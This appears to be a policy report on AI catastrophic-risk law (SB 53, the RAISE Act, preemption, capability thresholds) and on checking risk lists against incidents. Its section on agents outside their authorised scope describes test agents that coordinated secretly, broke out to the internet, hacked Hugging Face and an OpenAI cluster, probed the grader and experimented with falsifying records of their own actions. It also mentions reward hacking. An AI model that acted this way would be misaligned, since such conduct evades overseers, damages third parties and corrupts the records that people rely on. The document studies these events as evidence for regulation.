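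- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

These invented cases show how much depends on the wording.

| Case | Within the definition? |
|---|---|
| A model gives a terrorist expert help with a nerve agent that injures 60 people | Yes, unless the same information was publicly available elsewhere |
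| An AI agent attacks a hospital network without supervision, and 60 patients die | Yes |
| Criminals direct a model through the same attack, step by step | Probably not, because people supervised it |
| Fraudsters use a model to steal $200,000 from each of 10,000 companies | No, because the $2 billion loss comes from many incidents |
| A chatbot's wrong medical advice kills 500 people over a year | No, because this is neither a listed cause nor a single incident |
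| False news written by AI wipes $50 billion off share prices | No, because a fall in the value of shares doesn't count as property damage |

In the third and most surprising case, the ransomware scenario that Murray and colleagues modelled, a criminal gang uses AI as a tool, so the attack would probably fall outside the definition however much damage it did. A court might also have to decide whether oversight is "meaningful" if, for example, a criminal chooses the target and then leaves the agent alone for a weekend.

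The exception for public information is a test of marginal risk with an unusually good baseline. It applies only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model, which is roughly the law's term for a general-purpose model. A developer therefore can't excuse its model's answers by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same ones. Otherwise, each new release could look harmless compared with the last.

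SB 53 sets no maximum probability for a catastrophe. Suppose one developer estimates a 1% chance that its model will cause such a catastrophe and another estimates 0.001%. Both can comply if they publish their frameworks, follow them and describe the risk honestly. The $1 billion figure helps determine which risks a developer has to assess and report, but the developer chooses its own thresholds for acting on them.

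The duty to report incidents is narrow too. If an agent breaks into another company's server during a test and copies its customer records, nobody is injured and the damage is probably far below $1 billion. The developer would have to report the break-in only if the agent had also deceived it to get around its controls, the deception had materially increased catastrophic risk, and the test was not designed to provoke such deception. Gomez and colleagues, cited by Schwab and colleagues, compared the Californian and European rules and found no way to add up related small incidents and no duty to report near misses. Both would be useful additions, and reports of near misses would give regulators evidence before anyone is hurt.

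### Other states and Congress

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The bill legislators originally passed set the casualty threshold at 100 people, but the amended version closely follows California's law. According to Anterola and colleagues, both laws set the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The two laws differ more in the duties they impose. Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report an incident, a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them, and fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations. The Act takes effect in January 2027.

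Illinois legislators were also considering a bill on severe AI risks in 2025, according to Chayes and colleagues. The bill included published safety plans and, unlike SB 53, yearly audits by outsiders.

A bipartisan draft bill in Congress also used California's numbers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Shared definitions help developers, since one risk assessment can serve for several laws. But copying the numbers adds no evidence for them, and SB 53's findings cite no study showing why the threshold should be 50 people instead of 20 or 500.

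The federal draft was stricter than SB 53 in other respects. Independent auditors would have checked large developers every six months, with access to their records, staff and systems. Fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day. In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI.

That exchange is a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to legislate that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation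 power* (2026). That July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which some state laws would give way to federal rules.

None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state law without Congress. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law at the start of December 2026. SB 53 therefore remains in force. The state law would give way to a federal law that preempted it, and California can also let developers meet SB 53's incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least equivalent.

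The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would have barred states from adding duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed a "floor" instead, which would override only weaker state laws (Broadband Breakfast). If Congress required incident reports within 15 days, for instance, New York could keep its 72-hour limit. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

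The trade group CCIA wants one national standard because conflicting rules are expensive, especially for small companies. This objection is weaker against laws like SB 53, whose main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, opposes a long freeze on state laws and told the panel that Keith covered, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." He would still leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

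### Capability, risk and harm thresholds

SB 53's $1 billion figure is a harm threshold because it specifies how bad an outcome must be. A risk threshold also accounts for likelihood, for example by limiting expected damage per year. A capability threshold specifies what a model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended network without help.

Harm thresholds and risk thresholds can cover different dangers. Suppose AI enables a million extra scams a year, each costing $10,000, for a total of $10 billion. No single scam comes near California's threshold. Now suppose AI creates a 1% yearly chance of an unsupervised attack on a power grid that would do $5 billion of damage. The expected damage is only $50 million a year, but the attack itself is far above the threshold. SB 53 would therefore cover only the grid attack, while a $1 billion limit on expected yearly damage would cover only the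 scams.

Capability thresholds are the most practical of the three because developers can test capabilities before release, but developers don't agree on where to set them. Anterola and colleagues compared developers' policies on cyberattacks as of mid-2026. OpenAI's thresholds depended on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depended on whether the model adds expected harm "at severe scale". A model could therefore cross one of OpenAI's thresholds without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyberattacks.

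Biological thresholds look more similar because they all refer to some form of uplift. OpenAI's refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" for novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's depends on whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, and Google DeepMind's refers to attackers with low or medium resources. None gives a number for how much help is too much.

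Anthropic has used a doubling of scores as a warning sign in its uplift trials. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as well as those without it, and the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1.97. Anterola and colleagues point out that the trials were small and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so nobody can tell whether Claude Opus 4.5 was really below the twofold threshold. Even a precise ratio would not show how many more attempts succeed with AI. Doubling a success rate of 1 in 1,000 adds one success per thousand attempts, while doubling a rate of 30% adds 300. A legislature that wanted to use "doubling" as a trigger would have to specify the task, the people, the time allowed and the tools available to the comparison group.

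Vague wording also lets a company decide what it meant after seeing the results. In April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that, read literally, its threshold for help with novel biological weapons already applied to "many models". It thought this reading was too literal for the risks it had in mind and planned to revise the wording. Anthropic may well be right, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is correcting poor wording or changing the threshold.

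### One model under several thresholds

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was a borderline case under several of these thresholds. AISI tested it on a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. The model finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, finished it in 2 of 10, and none of the earlier models that Anterola and colleagues list had done so.

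Anterola and colleagues propose extra safeguards for any model that can finish this attack within a fixed limit on how much text it processes per attempt. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both cross that threshold. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" risk under its own policy and added safeguards. Anthropic's published policy had no cyber threshold, so it didn't require precautions for Mythos Preview, the stronger model, though Anthropic could still take them.

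Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, to prevent one lucky attempt from deciding the result. But with the type of interval they chose, this is the same as requiring at least one success, since one success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.3%. Missing a capable model is a more worrying mistake, because a model that can finish the attack 10% of the time would still fail all ten attempts about a third of the time.

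0.9¹⁰ = about 35%

With 50 attempts, that chance falls to about 0.5%. A regulator who adopts this threshold should therefore require enough attempts to find the ability.

It is harder to decide whether Mythos Preview posed a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The test suggests that it could carry out a cyberattack without supervision, which is one of the causes listed in the law, but does not suggest that a single attack would do $1 billion of damage. Anterola and colleagues estimate that giving the public access to a model this capable could add about $68 billion of cybercrime damage a year. About 73% of that comes from phishing and other common attacks, none of which would reach the threshold on its own. The estimate depends mostly on the researchers' own assumptions and leaves out the benefits of AI for defence.

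The evidence about the size of single attacks is better. In 2017 the NotPetya malware did an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide, so a billion-dollar cyberattack is clearly foreseeable. A cautious developer should probably have assessed Mythos Preview as a possible catastrophic risk, although the law doesn't specify how likely an attack must be for the risk to count as "material".

Anterola and colleagues also tested the model against a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. They propose taking action when a company's AI progress stays at least five times faster than its past trend for three months. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 on Anthropic's version of a capability index, and 134 days later Mythos Preview scored 161. Scores had previously risen by 16.4 points a year.

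(161 − 145) / 134 × 365 = about 43.6 points a year

43.6 / 16.4 = about 2.7 times the trend

Mythos Preview is well below the proposed threshold of five times the usual rate of progress for three months. Anthropic's policy refers to a lower rate over a longer period, twice the usual rate for a year, but Anterola and colleagues show that both rules require the same total acceleration, a gain of 12 months. Three months at five times the usual rate gives 15 months of progress, and a year at twice the usual rate gives 24. Mythos Preview represented a gain of about seven months over its 134 days.

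If progress continued at 2.7 times the trend, the two rules would give different results. After a year, it would meet the speed condition in Anthropic's rule, though the company would also have to judge whether AI was plausibly responsible for much of the increase. It would never cross the other rule's fivefold threshold. A regulator choosing between the rules has to judge whether a short burst or a long period of faster progress is more dangerous.

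### Rules where no frontier developer is based

Most governments have to deal with models built by foreign companies. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 "AI middle powers", including the EU, that have no frontier developer. They used SB 53's computing threshold to define the frontier, so neither France's Mistral AI nor Canada's Cohere counted. For each place, they recorded the rules and policies in four areas as of 30 July 2026: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.

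Sixteen of the 20 have provisions in at least three areas and 11 have provisions in all four, but only five have more than one provision in every area. These counts include strategies and guidance as well as laws, so they don't mean that 16 require developers to assess risks. Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI. Outside the EU, none of the 20 legally requires a model's developer to evaluate it.

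Where duties to report AI failures exist, they often come from older rules for other industries. If a bank's chatbot gives thousands of customers the wrong account details, the bank may have to tell its financial regulator, because it had to report serious failures even before it used AI. The company that trained the model may have no duty to report the fault, although it could affect every other business that uses the model.

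Prohibitions have a similar weakness. They address what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what an AI system can do. A ban on creating sexual images of children, for instance, lets police charge someone who makes them. But a model's ability to produce such images depends on its training data and safety training, which its developer chose long before the crime.

Middle powers have a practical reason to concentrate on users and local businesses, since they can't license or tax a developer based elsewhere. They can still set conditions for selling a model in their markets, but rules that require only documents may achieve little. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that a developer can cheaply give European customers detailed risk assessments and customers elsewhere the minimum, while selling the same model to both. A government that wants a safer model therefore has to require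 safeguards in the model itself. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting duties for AI providers that are among the most demanding in the study.

These counts have the same limitation as counts of risks in the literature. One enforceable duty to test a model may protect people better than ten paragraphs in a national strategy. The study's distinction between binding and non-binding provisions helps, but it doesn't show how often regulators enforce the binding ones.

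### The laws and the expert ranking

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's Governance Map classifies laws and policy documents by the risk categories used in the Initiative's repository, and by legal status and stage of development. To find out whether a law does anything about a risk, researchers still have to read what it requires and of whom. The table shows what, if anything, SB 53 requires, and of whom, for the five risks that the Delphi panel of 272 experts rated most severe.

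| Risk | SB 53 | Other rules |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Covered if they could lead to a listed catastrophe | EU duties for the most capable models |
| Competitive dynamics | Not covered | Indirectly, through rules that bind all competitors |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Covered, except for cyberattacks under human direction | EU duties and criminal law |
| Power centralization | Not covered | Competition law, mostly written before modern AI |
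| False information | Not covered | Some laws on deepfakes, and the EU code's rules on manipulation |

Timing explains part of the mismatch. The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025, the month Newsom signed SB 53, so the legislature could not have used the results. The legislature did have the experts' report, which divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to Industry Insider's *State Releases Frontier AI Policy Study Amid Looming Threat of Federal Limits*. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the same categories. SB 53's findings on catastrophic risk mention malicious uses and malfunctions but not systemic risks, the category that best fits power centralization and competitive dynamics.

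Those two risks are also difficult to write into a law about incidents. An inspector can ask whether a model helped make a weapon on a particular day, but a race between developers has no such date, and each company can say it is only responding to the others. Power can become concentrated through legal sales and government contracts, and SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. For these risks, competition law or limits on what governments may do with AI would probably work better than a harm threshold.

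Legislators did act on false information, but through separate laws. Newsom's veto message mentions that year's bills on misinformation and deepfakes. Laws against false statements can also restrict legitimate speech, which the US Constitution strongly protects. The White House's 2026 proposal to Congress includes preventing censorship among its principles.

The experts and the legislators also meant different things by "catastrophe". The Delphi panel's top level began at over a million deaths or $100 billion, so California's financial threshold is 100 times lower. An incident with 51 casualties would be only "substantial" on the panel's scale, two levels below "catastrophic". SB 53 therefore covers many disasters smaller than those the experts had in mind when they ranked the most severe risks, but only disasters that come from one of its three listed causes.

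## Checking the list against events and revising it

SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice focus on dangers that experts had described by 2025. Some of those dangers have since appeared, and others have done less damage than people feared. AI has also harmed people in ways that few experts had studied closely. To learn from this, regulators first need a reliable record of what went wrong.

### Where incident reports come from

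Three trackers of AI incidents depend heavily on journalists. Editors of the public AI Incident Database gather reports of harm or near harm from AI, mostly from the press, and group reports of the same event. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, from the group behind the risk repository, uses a language model to sort that database's incidents by type of risk. The OECD's incident monitor finds news articles automatically.

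Legal reporting duties provide a second source. Under the EU's AI Act, companies have between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, according to *Scheming in the wild* (2026), and California and New York set their own deadlines. These reports can explain much more than a news story. Under the third draft of the EU's code, developers were asked to reconstruct the chain of events and analyse the root cause, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). Most legal reports go only to officials, though California's emergency office will publish anonymised summaries once a year, starting in 2027.

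The AI Incident Database has automatically sorted 988 incidents into the domains of the MIT taxonomy. The table compares these incidents with the risks researchers described in the 2024 version of the MIT repository.

| Domain | Share of described risks | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 16% | 29% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 26% | 26% |
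| Discrimination and toxicity | 15% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 4% | 11% |
| Privacy and security | 12% | 8% |
| Human-computer interaction, and socioeconomic and environmental harm | 26% | 4% |

The database gives figures only for the five largest domains, so the last row combines the other two, which account for the remaining 40 incidents. Growing inequality or dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event for a newspaper to report, unlike a fraud, which has a victim and a date. The low count therefore doesn't show that researchers exaggerated these harms. Similarly, only 22 of the 988 incidents happened before deployment, but this may be because companies seldom publicise what goes wrong during development.

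### Why incident counts mislead

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between a harm and a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was responsible, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report and accept it as relevant. To use invented figures, suppose a shocking chatbot answer has a 90% chance of passing each filter, while a biased rejection of a job applicant has a 50% chance.

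Shocking answer: 0.9⁶ = about 53%

Biased rejection: 0.5⁶ = about 1.6%

The shocking answers would look 34 times as common as the biased rejections, even if both happened equally often.

Trends in incident counts are also hard to interpret. When the public pays more attention to AI, journalists report more incidents, but once AI becomes routine they may stop covering ordinary failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) discusses both effects and suggests that under-reporting is probably much the larger. A rise or fall in the count could therefore reflect a change in either harm or news coverage.

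Companies and victims can also hide incidents that would embarrass them. Bengio and colleagues note that people and institutions often hesitate to report AI fraud because they are embarrassed. A company that searches hard for misuse and publishes the results can look worse than one that doesn't search. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collects 487 incidents with AI agents, and its largest group of records came from a single research website. For 390 of the incidents, the sources didn't show whether any safeguard had worked.

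Incident counts are also hard to interpret without knowing how much the agents are used. If incidents double from 100 to 200 while use grows from one million tasks to ten million, the rate falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000. Few people outside the companies know how many tasks their agents carry out.

AI's part in a harm is often uncertain too. If a criminal uses a chatbot to correct the spelling in a fraudulent email, the victim might have fallen for the uncorrected version. An investigator would have to estimate what would have happened without AI. This is the same problem as measuring marginal risk, but with a single case and no control group.

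It isn't even clear what counts as one incident. A break-in by hundreds of agents could be counted once or hundreds of times. In his September speech to the Security Council, Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, which would at least make the counts comparable.

Incident records are good evidence that a type of harm can happen, and detailed ones can show how. But a regulator shouldn't rank risks by the number of recorded incidents, because that number is poor evidence of how often each harm happens.

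### Foreseen and observed: agents outside their authorised scope

By 2023 researchers had described AI systems that pursue a goal in ways their developers don't want, which Hendrycks and colleagues included under rogue AIs. The MIT repository's subdomain on AI pursuing its own goals mentions reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its developers did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an example from about a decade earlier, in which a program playing a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

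In July 2026 OpenAI ran a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without open access to the internet. Some of the tasks were impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Agents stuck on such tasks began leaving messages for one another through a shared internal service. They found a way onto the internet, broke into Hugging Face's systems and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

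OpenAI invited outside researchers to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and continued anyway, while others refused to take part. Many agents already had the answer they needed to pass, but believed an automatic grader would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

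The first explanation of the agents' motive was incomplete. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's data. A month later, METR concluded that they had mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked. Hiding the answers better would not stop agents that are trying to manipulate the grader.

METR's findings are also preliminary. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most extremely long, and left much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found mistakes in the agents' work but no specific lies, and it can't rule out that the model misled the investigators. A fuller inquiry would establish whether particular training runs caused the behaviour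 and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

In another case, Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

The lists of 2023 and 2024 described the hazard much better than how it would come about. Multi-agent risks were among the least often listed in the MIT repository, yet communication between agents turned individual attempts at cheating into a large attack. Few of the listed risks concerned the period before deployment, when the break-in happened. An assessor who relied on the lists would probably have prepared for a single misbehaving system that was already deployed.

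### Foreseen but weaker than feared: disinformation in the 2024 elections

More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024. That January, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk for the next two years, partly because AI had made forgeries easy to produce. Weidinger and colleagues had included disinformation in their 2021 list of risks from language models.

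Some of the predicted abuse did happen. Shortly before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. But there is little evidence that AI forgeries changed the result of a national election that year. Bengio and colleagues cite an industry estimate that AI produced only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media. AI companies that investigated influence campaigns on their services also found little sign that people had widely shared the campaigns' material.

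These figures are limited because fact-checkers can't always recognise AI-written text, and because one widely seen forgery could matter more than many that few people see. Still, the figures don't support the forecast that large numbers of AI forgeries would overwhelm elections.

The forecast overlooked that a campaign still has to get false content in front of people and persuade them. AI makes the content cheaper to produce, but Bengio and colleagues note that distribution often costs more than production. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor found that half of the cases involved no intention to deceive. For the rest, they judged that someone could have made similar content cheaply without AI. The marginal risk from AI was therefore small even where the content was harmful.

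An assessor should lower the risk estimate for mass-produced forgeries, but not for every kind of political manipulation. Chatbots that hold long private conversations with voters work differently from forgeries, and the 2024 elections provide little evidence about such chatbots.

### Little noticed beforehand: companion chatbots

Companion chatbots take the role of a friend, partner or other close companion, and some now have tens of millions of users. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which runs one of these services, after her 14-year-old son formed an intense attachment to a chatbot and killed himself. Other families later brought similar cases against AI companies.

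Earlier lists included the danger, but only as a short entry among many. Weidinger and colleagues warned in 2021 that people might trust a humanlike chatbot too much. NIST's 2024 profile mentions "emotional entanglement" under human-AI configuration, and the MIT repository includes emotional dependence in its subdomain on overreliance. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* had no chapter on the subject, while the 2026 edition discusses it in a chapter on human autonomy.

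The evidence is still hard to interpret. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment in about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and signs consistent with psychosis or mania in about 0.07%. With 700 million weekly users, that is roughly 1 million and 490,000 people, respectively.

700,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,050,000

700,000,000 × 0.0007 = 490,000

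ChatGPT is not mainly a companion service, and some of these people would have been ill even if they had never used it. Some studies link heavy use of companion chatbots to loneliness, though lonely people may also be more likely to use them heavily. Other studies find that these chatbots reduce loneliness. Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem.

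Incident counts give little help in assessing overreliance and unsafe use. This subdomain is not among the five largest in the AI Incident Database, although the automatic classification may have put some of its cases under toxic content or lack of robustness. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and warned that slow harms such as dependence are probably under-counted. Every account in the study came through someone else, such as a journalist or lawyer, so the children's own experience is missing.

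Earlier assessors could have tested for this danger without waiting for a lawsuit. They could have followed new users for several months and compared them with similar people who did not use the chatbots, to see whether the users slept less or saw fewer friends. Most testing effort went into what models could do in a single session, which can't reveal a harm that builds up over months.

### Three statements from February 2026

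Events since the second *International AI Safety Report* allow a check of its statements on loss of control, persuasion and cyberattacks.

Bengio and colleagues wrote that loss of control would require certain capabilities, a harmful tendency and an environment that provides the opportunity, and that current systems "lack the capabilities". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, announcing its September brief, quoted Bengio as saying that all three conditions "came together in a real system" that summer. However, the panel defines loss of control more broadly, and its brief does not predict severe loss of control.

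| Factor | What the Hugging Face break-in shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency | Agents broke their instructions to get a passing score, and some knew that the attack was outside their task | That they wanted lasting power or anything else unconnected with the test |
| Capability | Agents coordinated for days and broke into the systems of two companies without human direction | That they could survive a determined attempt to shut them down |
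| Environment | A shared service, large computing budgets and reduced safeguards gave them the opportunity | How often the same models would behave this way in ordinary use |

OpenAI regained control by stopping the test and isolating the research model, so the break-in doesn't meet the safety report's definition, which requires regaining control to be impossible or extremely costly. The statement about capabilities may therefore still be correct, but some of the reasons behind it are now weaker. Bengio and colleagues had written that agents lose track of long tasks, and that when models show worrying behaviour, they usually fail in basic ways or someone detects it. But in July the agents kept several projects going for days, and OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, eight days after the agents started attacking Hugging Face.

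METR found that the agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and that at least 7% of the transcripts contained small successful experiments of this kind. The agents were mainly trying to fool the grader, not to hide from OpenAI's staff. This is only partly reassuring, because the same skill would work against human overseers.

OpenAI's later experiments provide the best evidence about the environment. In the same test, models were over 100 times less likely to try to compromise computer systems when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for public versions of ChatGPT. This is strong evidence that safeguards help with this behaviour, though it comes from the company that failed to use them. The panel concludes that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity and, more seriously, that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break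 safety instructions.

**Persuasion.** The safety report stated that AI is often at least as persuasive as non-experts, but that evidence beyond experiments is limited. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from AISI and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

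The comparison with non-experts is therefore out of date. Donating money is also a better measure than answering a questionnaire, because it costs the participant something. But the participants had agreed to join a study, and the experiment doesn't show that AI manipulation is common elsewhere. That part of the February statement still needs evidence from real campaigns.

**Cyberattacks.** In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI could automate many parts of a cyberattack but could not yet carry one out alone. By April, Claude Mythos Preview had completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version of the model completed it in 6 of 10. In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Humans had asked the agents to hack something, but nobody chose Hugging Face as the target or directed the attack.

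AISI also tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would attack systems it had no permission to touch. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, an early version completed an unrequested attack on a simulated software supplier or similar target in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). No real system was at risk, and the safeguards are on for ordinary users.

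The safety report's other main statement about cyberattacks, that it was uncertain whether AI had increased their total number or severity, has held up better. This is still uncertain because a few well-documented break-ins don't show how attacks have changed overall. Claims about what AI "cannot yet" do should therefore give the date of the evidence and name the test that would disprove them.

### When to change the list

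A regulator needs stronger evidence to remove a risk from a watch list than to add one, because removal can leave people unprotected. Adding a risk has little downside, so a plausible pathway to harm and one good demonstration may be enough.

| Change | Evidence that supports it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Add | A harm or near miss that existing entries describe badly, or a new ability that completes a plausible pathway | Coordination between agents in separate tests |
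| Merge | Two risks have similar causes and need the same safeguards | The EU's code put automated AI research under loss of control |
| Split | One entry covers pathways that need different safeguards | Mass-produced forgeries and private persuasion by chatbots |
| Downgrade | Many opportunities for harm passed with little damage | AI forgeries in elections |
| Drop | A necessary step on the pathway turns out to be impossible | Saccharin as a cause of cancer in people |

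Saccharin, one of the substances behind the American disputes of the 1970s, shows how long it can take to remove an entry from a list. The US government listed the sweetener as a likely human carcinogen in 1981 because it had caused bladder tumours in rats, and removed it in 2000 after research indicated that the tumours arose through a process unlikely to occur in people. That finding was much better evidence for removal than a few years without reported illness would have been.

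A few years without a disaster reveal little about how likely a rare one is. Suppose an assessor thinks the yearly probability of a disaster is either 5% or 0.1%, and considers the two figures equally likely. After three years without a disaster, she should still give the higher figure a 46% chance of being right.

(0.5 × 0.95³) / (0.5 × 0.95³ + 0.5 × 0.999³) = about 46%

The absence of harm is more informative when there have been many opportunities for it. If AI forgeries had a one in ten chance of deciding any given election, the chance that they would decide none of 60 would be about 0.2%.

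0.9⁶⁰ = about 0.2%

This calculation assumes that the elections were independent and that somebody would have noticed a decisive forgery. If both hold, an assessor could reject the one-in-ten forecast after a single year but keep a rare catastrophe on the list for decades.

A regulator can also downgrade a risk without abolishing the safeguards against it. It could make tests less frequent, keep collecting reports and specify what would restore the earlier ranking. For election forgeries, that might be several cases in which a forgery reached millions of people before anyone corrected it.

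### How laws allow for updates

As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to consider each year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. The Commission can itself add a high-risk use or adjust the computing threshold, but a new ban, such as the one on "nudification" apps, needs legislation.

The California department that reviews SB 53's definitions each year can only recommend changes to the legislature. This protects companies from sudden changes by officials but slows updates. The review doesn't cover the law's three listed causes of catastrophe, so legislators would have to decide on their own to consider other harms, such as those from companion chatbots. California passed a separate law on these chatbots in October 2025.

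Annual reviews suit slow changes, such as the growth of companion services, but are too infrequent for agents whose abilities change within months. A law could also require a review after particular events, such as an unauthorised break-in by an AI agent or a test result above a stated level. The regulator would then have, say, 90 days to change the list or publish its reasons for leaving it unchanged. Emergency additions could expire after two years unless the legislature renewed them, so that not every incident leads to a permanent duty.

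Whoever revises a list should keep the old versions, with the date of each change and the evidence for it. Otherwise nobody can check how accurate earlier assessments were.

### Hindsight and successful warnings

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In 1972 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities to events they believed had happened.

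People could easily make the same mistake about the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In late May, one internal team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not understand how significant this was. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded earlier to some of the signs.

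To judge how serious the failure was, an investigator would need to know how many similar warnings came to nothing. Ignoring one was careless if OpenAI's staff received five that month, but if they received 5,000, the main fault may have been a system that couldn't separate important warnings from the rest. The investigator could give reviewers a mixed sample of old warnings, without revealing which ones preceded the break-in, and ask which they would have acted on.

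OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it had improved that monitoring using what it learned from the investigation, so the estimate is evidence that OpenAI could catch a repeat of the same attack, and weaker evidence that it would catch a different one.

Hindsight can also make risk lists look more accurate than they were. "AI pursuing its own goals" is broad enough to match many kinds of failure, so a match is weak evidence that the list predicted the event. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to American investors, has this problem. It counts an incident as covered if the company had disclosed that type of risk, and notes that comparing the descriptions themselves would produce fewer matches. A fair test of a list should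 also count the listed dangers that didn't appear. Specific forecasts are easier to test. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" and feared it might be the last before a disaster. Further clear warnings before then would prove that fear wrong.

A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster can later look like a false alarm. Before 1 January 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that might misread the new year, and few serious failures followed. Critics pointed out that some countries had spent little and also had few failures. Defenders replied that those countries depended less on computers or benefited from repairs made elsewhere. Neither side could check what would have happened without the repairs.

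The same question applies, on a smaller scale, to the 2024 elections. In February of that year, American regulators declared automated calls with AI voices illegal without the recipient's consent, and 20 technology companies promised to act against deceptive election content. These measures may have prevented some forgeries, but they don't easily explain why the deception that did occur required so little AI. Most of the case for downgrading the risk therefore still holds.

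Regulators can avoid some of these disputes by planning the comparison before they act. They could introduce a safeguard in one region or for one group of users first, record how many attempts it stops, and test the same system without it in a secure setting. OpenAI made this kind of comparison when it tested its models with and without the public version's safeguards, although it did so after the damage. For biological weapons, developers can measure how often safeguards stop a tester posing as an attacker, but not how many attacks the safeguards have prevented. Legislators asked to remove such a safeguard because no attack has happened should first request those test results.
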